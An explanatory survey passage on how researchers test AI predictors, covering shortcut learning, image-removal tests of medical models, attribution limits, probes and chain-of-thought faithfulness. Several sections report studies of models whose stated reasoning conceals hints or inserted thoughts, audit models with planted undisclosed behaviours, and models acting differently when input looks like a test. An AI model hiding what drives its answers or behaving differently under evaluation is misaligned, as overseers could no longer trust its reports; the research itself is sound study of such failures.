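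$$k(P,P')=\min\{\,c(q) : A_P(q)\neq A_{P'}(q)\,\}$$

Here $q$ is an edit, $c(q)$ is the amount of resources it requires, and $A_P(q)$ is the answer that model $P$ predicts. The two models behave identically under every edit for which $c(q)$ is below this threshold, so testing with such edits cannot tell them apart.

The procedure starts with all the candidate models that fit the data. It finds an edit on which two candidates disagree, runs it on the real system and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong answer. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree on every allowed edit up to a chosen cost, $R$. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if a correct model was among the original candidates, all the remaining ones match the real system on every allowed edit up to that cost, including edits that nobody has run. If the system's answers are free of noise, this guarantee holds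 with certainty.

Any method provably needs at least as much effort as it takes to separate the true model from whichever rival within the limit is hardest to rule out. If each edit gets a yes-or-no answer and the candidates fall into $C$ groups that behave differently, some cases need at least $\log_2 C$ edits, which is about 10 for 1,000 groups. Finding the separating edit that takes the least effort can also require a great deal of computation. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although it becomes manageable if each edit may change only a few things.

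For the digit networks, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, with colour changes of up to half the scale from green to red. The total cost was 4.0, compared with 33.9 for randomly chosen edits. The researchers checked the guarantees by running every allowed edit, and every guarantee held wherever the network's true rule was among the candidates. Each guarantee covers only edits to one image and describes what the network does, so if a network reads colour, the guarantee certifies that it does.

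The guarantee is reliable only if the true rule is among the candidates. In three networks, the researchers added a connection that none of the candidates allowed for. When the tests included direct changes to a unit inside these networks, 97% of the runs that allowed more testing ended with a false guarantee. The procedure tries only edits on which the candidates disagree, and here they all made the same mistake. Twenty further edits chosen at random exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Random edits are an inefficient way to choose between known candidates, but they can reveal that the true rule is not among them.

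### Rivals that nobody listed

Stress tests in hospitals also miss flaws they weren't designed to find. Drawing ink on photographs won't reveal that a program that diagnoses skin lesions also relies on the ruler some doctors place beside a lesion. Passing one test is also little reason to expect a program to pass another. Among the retrained copies of BERT, scores on one stress test poorly predicted scores on most others.

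One way to find new rival explanations for a model's answers is to start from its mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 in which a misleading cue seemed to have caused the error, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each cue, the researchers generated ten pictures with it and ten without. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

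The best of 15 models correctly answered 51% of the questions about pictures with a cue, where guessing would give 41%, and 82% of ordinary questions from the same sources. Yang and colleagues chose the cues because they had misled a model, so these figures don't show how often such cues cause errors in normal use. The method also finds only shortcuts that have already produced a wrong answer, so it misses any that work throughout the available data.

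### The rule of three

Even a well-designed test has a limited number of trials. If a predictor fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits the general result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. The test is much less likely to detect lower rates. A predictor that fails once in 5,000 trials on average would complete 3,000 without a failure 55% of the time. A single failure in the 3,000 raises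 the bound to about 0.16%.

A system that passes a small test may still fail often. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives upper bounds on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a robot exam of 100 trials, in which a skill that triggers a safety stop 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing all 100 trials without one.

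The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 photographs come from 300 patients, and photographs of the same patient tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to that from 300 trials and the bound is closer to 1%. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports no rejections among a group of AI-written programs for 25 tasks. The upper bound is 4.95% of programs if the programs are independent, but 11.29% of tasks if only the tasks are independent.

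The bound applies only to the population that supplied the trials. Suppose a clinic draws violet ink beside 3,000 randomly chosen harmless moles, one per patient, and the program's verdict never changes. The clinic can be fairly confident that violet ink changes the verdict for fewer than one in 1,000 such moles among its own patients. The result doesn't cover blue ink or a clinic with different cameras. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms in 20 trials and likewise warns that this is no guarantee for kinds of component missing from the test. The bound also fails to carry over to ordinary use if a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

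### Medical questions with the image removed

Developers of AI models that answer questions about pictures often report scores on medical exams that combine a patient's history with a scan or photograph. A model could answer these questions from the text alone, without reading the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested for this by removing or replacing the images.

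Researchers first removed the images from 743 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). They then repeated the test on 175 of the journal's questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | NEJM questions: with image | Without | Image needed: with image | Without | Swap test: original image | Swapped |
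|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 67.4 | 37.1 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 33.7 | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 46.3 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 41.7 |

The high scores without images in the first test show that the exam is a poor measure of how well a model reads images. They are not a fault in themselves, because a good doctor can often make a diagnosis from the history. A second set of questions, from the medical journal *JAMA*, was an even poorer measure, because GPT-5 scored 86.6% on it with images and 82.9% without.

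The 175 questions are more revealing. GPT-5 got 66 right without the images, far too many for luck, since guessing would give 35 (20%). Much of its advantage came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its score without images fell to exactly 20%. The model may have inferred answers from the way the options were put together, or recognised questions from its training data by their options. Gu and colleagues note that many of the questions are public. Such leaks are hard to rule out from scores. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proves that if the test cases may have been in the training data, an evaluation based only on a model's outputs on them is accurate only when nearly all cases come from a small set of possible inputs.

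None of this shows that GPT-5 ignored the images when it had them. The images raised its score on the 175 questions by 29 points, and it may have used them even on questions it could answer without them.

The swap test addresses this more directly. Gu and colleagues take the falls of 24 to 34 points in the newer models as a sign that these models match images to familiar answers instead of interpreting them, though they concede that the new images may have been harder. The figures are also good evidence that the models use the image. If GPT-5 had ignored the swap, it would have repeated the original answer, now wrong, in 83.3% of cases and been right in at most 16.7%. It was right in 51.7%, so at least 35% of its answers must have depended on the new image.

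GPT-4o's results show why the contract has to be set before a model is scored. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, which is what a hospital would want if a scan failed to upload. But Gu and colleagues average their tests into one robustness score. The first test penalises a large drop in score without the image, while the second penalises doing well without it. The missing image is a difficulty to overcome in the first test and a reason not to answer in the second, so the average doesn't correspond to any one contract.

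*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal test with four leading models on six collections of questions about images and videos. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and often described pictures they had not been given. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on most kinds of question. The result of a removal test therefore depends on how the tester words the request.

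The figure of 70% to 80% overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six collections has only yes-or-no questions, so a model with 70% accuracy would keep 71% of its score there by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues also propose cleaning a test by removing every question that any of the models being compared gets right without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three collections. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions, so the filter also removes many sound questions. On one cleaned collection, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the filter had kept questions whose text led it to wrong answers.

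Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the text of questions and answers from a chest X-ray collection, without giving it any images. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the wording of the questions gives away many answers. It doesn't show whether the leading models use those clues, and the researchers say explicitly that they don't claim models never use images.

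How much the image contributes depends heavily on the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions with and without the image. The image raised accuracy by 1.2 points on a collection of expert medical questions and by 77.3 points on questions about scanned documents. (GPT-5.5 returned no answer to 38% of the questions even with the image, so the first figure may be too low.)

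Challenging a model's answer may not reveal whether the answer has any basis in the image. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested this with 60 questions from Italian medical exams. When falsely told that there was a consensus for another answer, the model gave up 94.4% of the diagnoses it had made from the real image and 98.1% of those it had made from a blank one. Milder doubt overturned more of the diagnoses made from real images than of those made from blank ones.

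Lotfinia and colleagues explain why removing the image is a weak test. When they replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, three of the models that do use X-rays gave only "no" answers to questions about whether a condition was present. Their accuracy on the questions they answered was therefore the share for which "no" was correct. A model's score without the image thus depends on its default answer and is little evidence of how it uses an X-ray.

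The main test keeps the question but swaps in another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer is either the same or the opposite. The score is the share of correct answers that change when the new X-ray has the opposite answer, minus the share that change when it has the same answer. Any system that gives the same answer whatever the image scores zero, so guessing well from the text doesn't help. Gemma-4-26B scored 31 points. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model made for medicine, scored zero because it said yes to every question. Always saying yes would have been 100% accurate on the part of the test where every condition was present.

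The systems ranked differently when the researchers also covered the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the condition. A simple classifier that uses only image features had the largest difference in the swap test, 42 points, but changed only 6% of its correct answers when the region was covered. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 34%. A low figure doesn't prove that a system relies on the wrong part of the image, because signs of disease can extend beyond the marked region. When two radiologists took a version of the same test, one changed 38% of their correct answers and the other 13%.

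Passing the swap test shows that a system's answers depend on something in the X-ray that correlates with the condition. This could be the condition itself or a chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. X-rays of different patients differ in too many ways to separate these possibilities, so researchers would need pairs of X-rays edited to differ only in the condition.

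## What explanations and stated reasoning can establish

A faithful explanation would show whether a program's answer depends on the disease or on a chest tube. Engineers can compute an explanation from a program's inputs or its internal activity. If the program is a language model, they can also read the reasoning it writes before its answer. Either kind can be wrong, so researchers test explanations much as they test predictors. They plant a known cause and check whether the explanation identifies it.

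### One attribution method, step by step

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on a particular output. A common method, integrated gradients, compares the actual input $x$ with a baseline $b$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It moves from $b$ to $x$ in a straight line and measures along the way how steeply the output responds to each input. The score for input $j$ is

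$$\phi_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the program and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered so far.

Suppose a pneumonia program has only two inputs, the cloudiness of the lungs $L$ and the brightness of the hospital's metal token $T$, both between 0 and 1. Its output is the probability of pneumonia:

$$f(L,T)=0.1+0.3L+0.5LT$$

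For cloudy lungs and a bright token, both inputs are 1 and the output is 0.9. At the baseline, both inputs are 0 and the output is 0.1. Along the path between them, $L$ and $T$ both equal $\alpha$. The slope for cloudiness is $0.3+0.5\alpha$, which averages 0.55 over the path, and the slope for the token is $0.5\alpha$, which averages 0.25. These averages are the scores, and they add up to 0.80, the rise in output from 0.1 to 0.9.

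Removing the token would lower the output from 0.9 to 0.4, a fall of 0.5, but integrated gradients gives the token a score of only 0.25. This is because the program multiplies the token by the cloudiness, and integrated gradients splits their joint effect equally between them. The score is the token's share of the total rise in the output, whereas the hospital wants to know what the output would be without the token.

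### What attribution provably cannot show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the score and the program's behaviour can be completely unrelated. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. It is linear if, when a program adds up separate contributions, each input's score depends only on its own contribution. Integrated gradients and SHAP, two popular methods, have both properties. SHAP usually takes the training data as its baseline.

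A small example shows the trouble with these properties. Suppose the token's brightness $t$ adds $4t(1-t)$ to a risk score, regardless of the other inputs. This contribution is 0 both when the token is absent ($t=0$) and when it is fully bright ($t=1$), so a fully bright token must get an attribution of 0. Yet dimming it to 0.9 raises the score by 0.36. Now suppose that in another program the contribution rises from 0 to 0.5 around $t=0.5$ and is flat elsewhere. A fully bright token then gets an attribution of 0.5, although dimming it slightly doesn't change the score.

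Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the class of possible programs is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks. Suppose a user wants to know whether a program responds to small changes in the token. Some program that responds and some program that doesn't will have the same attribution. For any rule that decides from the attribution alone,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

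Sensitivity is the rule's lowest probability of detecting a response, across all programs that respond. Specificity is its lowest probability of clearing a program, across all programs that don't respond. For a coin toss, the two add up to 1.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for the networks that engineers train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and compared the attributions with the effect of changing one input by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. Methods that use only the slope near the actual input did better on some tabular data sets, but no method beat guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, while a metal token covers many pixels.

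They recommend testing the program directly by changing the input and running it again. This is the matched test from the previous section. An attribution can still suggest which change to try.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

People often want explanations because they don't know what to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the added feature if adding it to other images switched the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

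When the tag was in the picture, heatmaps from the shortcut networks highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag (1 means identical) ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four attribution methods. But heatmaps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

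Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the tag, the only images an engineer would have if nobody suspected the tag. They conclude that the heatmaps gave no warning, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps for hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. However, an engineer with a single network has no normal network to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and concludes that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

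Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Participants saw | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
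|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who didn't know about the shortcut never clearly rejected the network that used it. Among those who knew, only the group given concept scores clearly rejected it. Concept scores measure how much an output depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes, so someone has to name the right one. Influential training images didn't help participants tell the networks apart.

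A program can suggest which patterns to suspect. *UNMASK* has a language model read training sentences and propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that can run on every sentence. It keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. For example, in data on whether one sentence implies another, the word "never" nearly triples the odds that the label is "contradiction". *UNMASK* also edits each pattern out of a sentence without changing the meaning, and checks whether the classifier becomes less sure of the associated label.

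The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and that RoBERTa, a similar language model, relied on six. They confirmed none on film reviews. Two classifiers trained on the same data can therefore use different shortcuts, which the data alone would not reveal. The nine out of ten covers only patterns that the method proposed, and nobody knows how many shortcuts it missed.

### Looking inside the network

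As a network processes an input, its units produce numbers called activations. A probe is a small predictor trained to infer some fact from these numbers.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option A. They kept only the cases where the model's written reasoning didn't mention the hint. A probe applied to the model's activations at the end of that reasoning identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in every setting for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower in Llama, though still well above chance.

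The probes identified the hint just as well when the model had not followed it, so finding the hint in the network doesn't show that the model used it. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained a second probe, on cases where the model chose the hinted option, to judge whether it would have chosen the same option without the hint. This probe did better than GPT-5 nano, a small language model that read the full written reasoning. A probe applied before the model had written a word was about as good as GPT-5 nano at predicting whether the hint would change the answer.

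A stronger reader than GPT-5 nano might match the probes. The probes were also trained on thousands of questions with the same kinds of hint, and an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples. Probes can also take shortcuts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes for a concept often score highly while relying heavily on things that merely accompany it. A probe for "pneumonia" might therefore be detecting the token while appearing to confirm that the network had learned about lungs.

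Sparse autoencoders do not need labelled examples. They learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will represent something recognisable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well at changing a network's behaviour. Features that look meaningful are therefore weak evidence that the method has found what the network uses.

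Researchers have also begun to search for shortcuts by tracing how one internal feature affects another. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds the feature that most influences an answer such as "hummingbird", then, without human labels, looks for other features that drive that feature but rarely appear in the same pictures. The published results are examples, including shortcuts for hummingbirds and freight cars, so they don't show how often the method detects shortcuts.

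*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) gives more precise figures for programs that read an image and a text together. Its method edits each input and measures how much of the prediction depends on the image, the text or their combination. The text accounted for 71.7% of the attribution in ordinary chest X-ray cases, but the image accounted for 77.7% when the X-ray carried a planted hospital token. The researchers flagged predictions whose attribution was split differently from that of 100 reference cases. This should work well when the shortcut is rare, though relying on the token would look normal if most of the reference X-rays carried it.

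Another weakness of tests with planted faults is that the result depends on how the researchers planted them. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, that it doesn't disclose when asked. An automated investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on invented documents than in those trained on demonstrations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that the training method strongly affects how readable a planted behaviour is. A detection rate for planted faults may therefore be a poor guide to faults that arise on their own.

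In *AuditBench*, some tools for inspecting a model's internals helped the investigator, but it did best with tools that only sent the model varied prompts and read its replies. For now, internal inspection is more useful for raising suspicions than for settling them. Oh and Jin point out that even a perfect trace of a network's workings would describe the network rather than the disease it makes predictions about.

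### How researchers test written reasoning

Before they answer, many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that reads like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought can be misleading and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model.

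Researchers can test a chain of thought by adding a hint to the question, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, and checking whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts an answer as shortcut reasoning if it is right with the hint and wrong without it. This definition identifies reliance on a hint but not concealment, because it also covers answers whose reasoning openly credits the hint.

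Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a thought into a model's chain, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and checks whether the model's output mentions the influence. It found that the insertions affected the answers but the models' outputs did not mention this. Stated reasoning can therefore influence an answer without being a full account of it.

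### Accuracy and faithfulness in RFEval

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) turned the second approach into a test with 7,186 items, covering subjects such as mathematics, code and law. A model first answers a question normally. The researchers then put a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Another language model records which answer each part of the text supports.

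The result counts as faithful only if it meets three conditions:

$$\text{faithful}=\chi(o)\times\chi(o')\times\kappa(o,o')$$

Here $o$ is the normal text, $o'$ is the text after the insertion, and each factor is 1 or 0. Stance consistency, $\chi$, is 1 if every part of the text supports the same answer, or if a specific error is identified before the supported answer changes. Causal influence, $\kappa$, is 1 if the insertion changes either the final answer or the answer that the model's own reasoning supports.

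Suppose a model normally concludes B, and the researchers insert a flawed argument for C. If the model goes on to conclude C, it is faithful but wrong. If it answers B without mentioning the flaw, it is unfaithful, because its text doesn't explain its answer. Both verdicts are reasonable. But the formula also counts the model as unfaithful if it points out the flaw and returns to B. Its text is consistent in this case, but $\kappa$ is 0 because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed, so a model that openly caught every planted error would score zero.

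Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of results were unfaithful. Most failures came from inconsistent text after the insertion, so the problem with $\kappa$ probably explains only a minority of them. Code and mathematics had the lowest shares of faithful results, at 24% and 28%, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that silent corrections are more likely in mathematics because a model has to repair an error to finish the problem.

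In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the faithful share, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. This reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers, so a silent correction gets the same reward as an explained one.

The correlation between accuracy and the faithfulness of written reasoning was 0.09. Each point is one model's average on one task, after subtracting what is typical of that model and that task. The figure therefore doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones, or good models with bad ones. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.31, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Still, someone who knows only that a model is unusually accurate on a task has little reason to expect its reasoning to be unusually faithful.

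### Correct diagnoses with lower scores

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) tested six language models on 150 questions from a US medical licensing exam collection. Each model answered and named about five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The causal faithfulness score is the share of the named concepts whose removal changed the answer. Surprisingly, it averaged lower for correct answers (0.212) than for wrong ones (0.398).

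Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But a model could also get this score without taking shortcuts. Suppose a patient has two findings that each point clearly to the same disease, and a doctor relies on both. Removing either one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the doctor scores zero. Easy questions, which models usually answer correctly, often contain several sufficient clues. Consistent with this explanation, the scores rose with the difficulty of the question.

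An unsure model may change its answer after any edit to the question. The study also included ten unedited repeats of each question, which give a rough idea of how much of the score is due to chance.

| Model | Repeat runs that departed from the usual answer | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 33% |
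| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 28% |

If the two experiments used the same settings, removing a concept changed OpenBioLLM's answers little more than repeating the question would have, while most of the changes in MedGemma's answers must have a cause other than variation between repeated runs. Across all the models, less consistent answers tended to have higher faithfulness scores (the correlation between consistency and faithfulness was −0.466). Bolla and colleagues interpret this as a warning about stable shortcuts, but it would also be expected if the faithfulness score partly measures instability.

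In the study's worked example, a case about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini named "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept, and the researchers counted it as a real cause of the answer. But the syndrome is the model's own diagnosis and never appears in the published summary of the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they named. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from which concepts they happen to list and how they word them, rather than from unrelated reasons for their answers.

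The study establishes that a doctor can't assume a model's answer depended on every concept in its explanation. It is only weak evidence that correct answers have worse reasons behind them than wrong answers do.

### When self-explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different definition, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. Another language model, the observer, then predicts the first model's decision about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it.

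If $A$ is the observer's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

An observer whose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% gains 10 of the 30 available percentage points, for a score of 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11% and 37%.

Any sensible remark about heart disease might help an observer, whatever its source. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the scores were 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model,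 though most of the help came from information an outsider could have supplied.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

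This study doesn't contradict the other two, because it measures something else. An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions even if the model could have reached them without writing it. It can also correctly list several influences on a decision, even if none of them was necessary by itself. And even with an average gain of a third, many individual explanations could still be misleading.

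An explanation can also help predict a model's verdicts while hiding a shortcut, for example when it cites the lesion but the verdicts depend on ink. Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases from the same data sets as the original cases to keep them realistic. If the ink and the lesion never point to different verdicts in those data, the explanation still scores well.

The criticism of the hint experiments is also fair. These experiments can detect a failure only when a hint sways the model, and obvious hints sway newer models less often. The experiments therefore detect fewer and fewer failures, whether or not the explanations have improved, and will eventually provide little evidence about models that resist the hints.

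### Whether reasoning models are right for the wrong reasons

By 2026, language models trained to reason were solving research problems, but researchers still disagreed about what the models' chains of thought were. A July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes the dispute. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that writing out steps improves accuracy, but adds that the text needn't reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be deleted.

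Several experiments support the view that a model's answer may not depend on its stated reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task did not decline. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. In another study, 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had very little effect on the answers to mathematical questions.

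Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the models do something between matching patterns and reasoning. On this view, the extra text a model writes before answering makes a good answer more likely, much as muttering can jog a person's memory, and its literal meaning matters little. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that the model reasons as a human would, and that some well-known negative results came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete. As evidence, he points to the chain of thought that OpenAI released for its solution to the unit distance problem, which concerns how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. But the released text is a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another AI model, so outsiders can't use it to check how closely the original text matched the computation.

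A general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt in May 2026. No solution existed for it to copy, so the result is strong evidence against the idea that such models only repeat what they have read. It is much weaker evidence against Kambhampati's account, which allows a model to combine familiar steps into a new argument. The result also doesn't show that the chain of thought was a faithful record, because a model, like a mathematician, can reach a correct proof by a process that differs from the one in its working notes.

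A proof contains the reasons its conclusion is true, and readers can examine them without knowing how anyone thought of them. A program called Lean can also check proofs. Someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean to check its work. A proof that passes is correct whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it, so readers don't need to find its author credible.

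A proof that Lean has checked also covers unfamiliar cases. A proof about all triangles holds for every triangle, whereas a high score on a sample of triangles is weak evidence of accuracy on other kinds. People still have to check the formal statement, because Lean can certify a proof of a theorem that isn't quite the one they meant.

When a proof checker such as Lean verifies a proof, the guarantee covers only that proof, not the model that wrote it. Even if a model has produced a thousand verified proofs, the next one still needs checking, and the record is no evidence that the model reads X-rays by looking at the lungs. Much of what people want from predictors can't be checked as Lean checks proofs. A biopsy can check a diagnosis of skin cancer, but it takes days and requires removing some of the patient's skin, and clinics use diagnostic programs partly to avoid doing biopsies on everyone.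 Software falls in between, because running a program on test cases checks it only on those cases.

Mitchell compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists use AlphaFold without knowing how it finds its answers, and people can use a reasoning model the same way if they can verify its results. When they can't verify them, Mitchell wants the model to get the right answer for the right reason, "so you can trust these things".

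Some explanations, like proofs, can be checked, which makes them useful even when they are unfaithful. If a skin program reports that a mole has an irregular border, a dermatologist can look at the border. The border's shape is evidence about the mole even if the program based its verdict on ink. It is weaker evidence than a proof because some harmless moles also have irregular borders.

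## How much evidence a deployed AI system needs

How much evidence a deployed AI system needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how likely someone is to catch it. A dermatologist who examines every mole in person hardly needs to trust a program that assesses moles, because its mistakes make little difference. A clinic that sends patients home based on the program's output alone does need to trust it, and so needs better evidence.

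### Trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues say that a person trusts a model if they believe it will uphold a contract and accept the risk that it won't. Trust therefore requires risk. A loan officer who relies on a credit score takes a risk because the applicant might default, but someone who asks a program a question they already know the answer to takes no risk.

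By this definition, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness. The 200 people who rated a dog-breed classifier for Adebayo and colleagues had nothing to lose by recommending a bad one, so their ratings are weak evidence of how a hospital would choose a model.

Trust is always in a particular contract, which holds in a particular context. Suppose a credit-scoring program is right half the time, no better than chance. A loan officer then learns from an explanation that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another. Its accuracy hasn't changed, but the officer can now rely on it for the first group and ignore it for the second. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell when it will be correct. Well-founded distrust is also useful,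 because it helps people avoid relying on the model when it is likely to be wrong.

Trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good models and attractive interfaces, so a doctor who trusts a program for its interface will often be right. The doctor's trust is still unwarranted, because the doctor would also trust a worse model with the same interface. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring people's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how far their trust was warranted.

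Suppose a clinic trusts the lesion reader because it scored 95% on a held-out test, and the vendor secretly replaces it with the marker reader. The score falls to 94.8%, nobody notices, and the clinic's trust stays the same. The score therefore justified only the clinic's trust that the program would be right on about 95% of cases like those in the test. Even while the clinic had the lesion reader, the score was not enough reason to trust that the program would cope if nurses began to mark every lesion.

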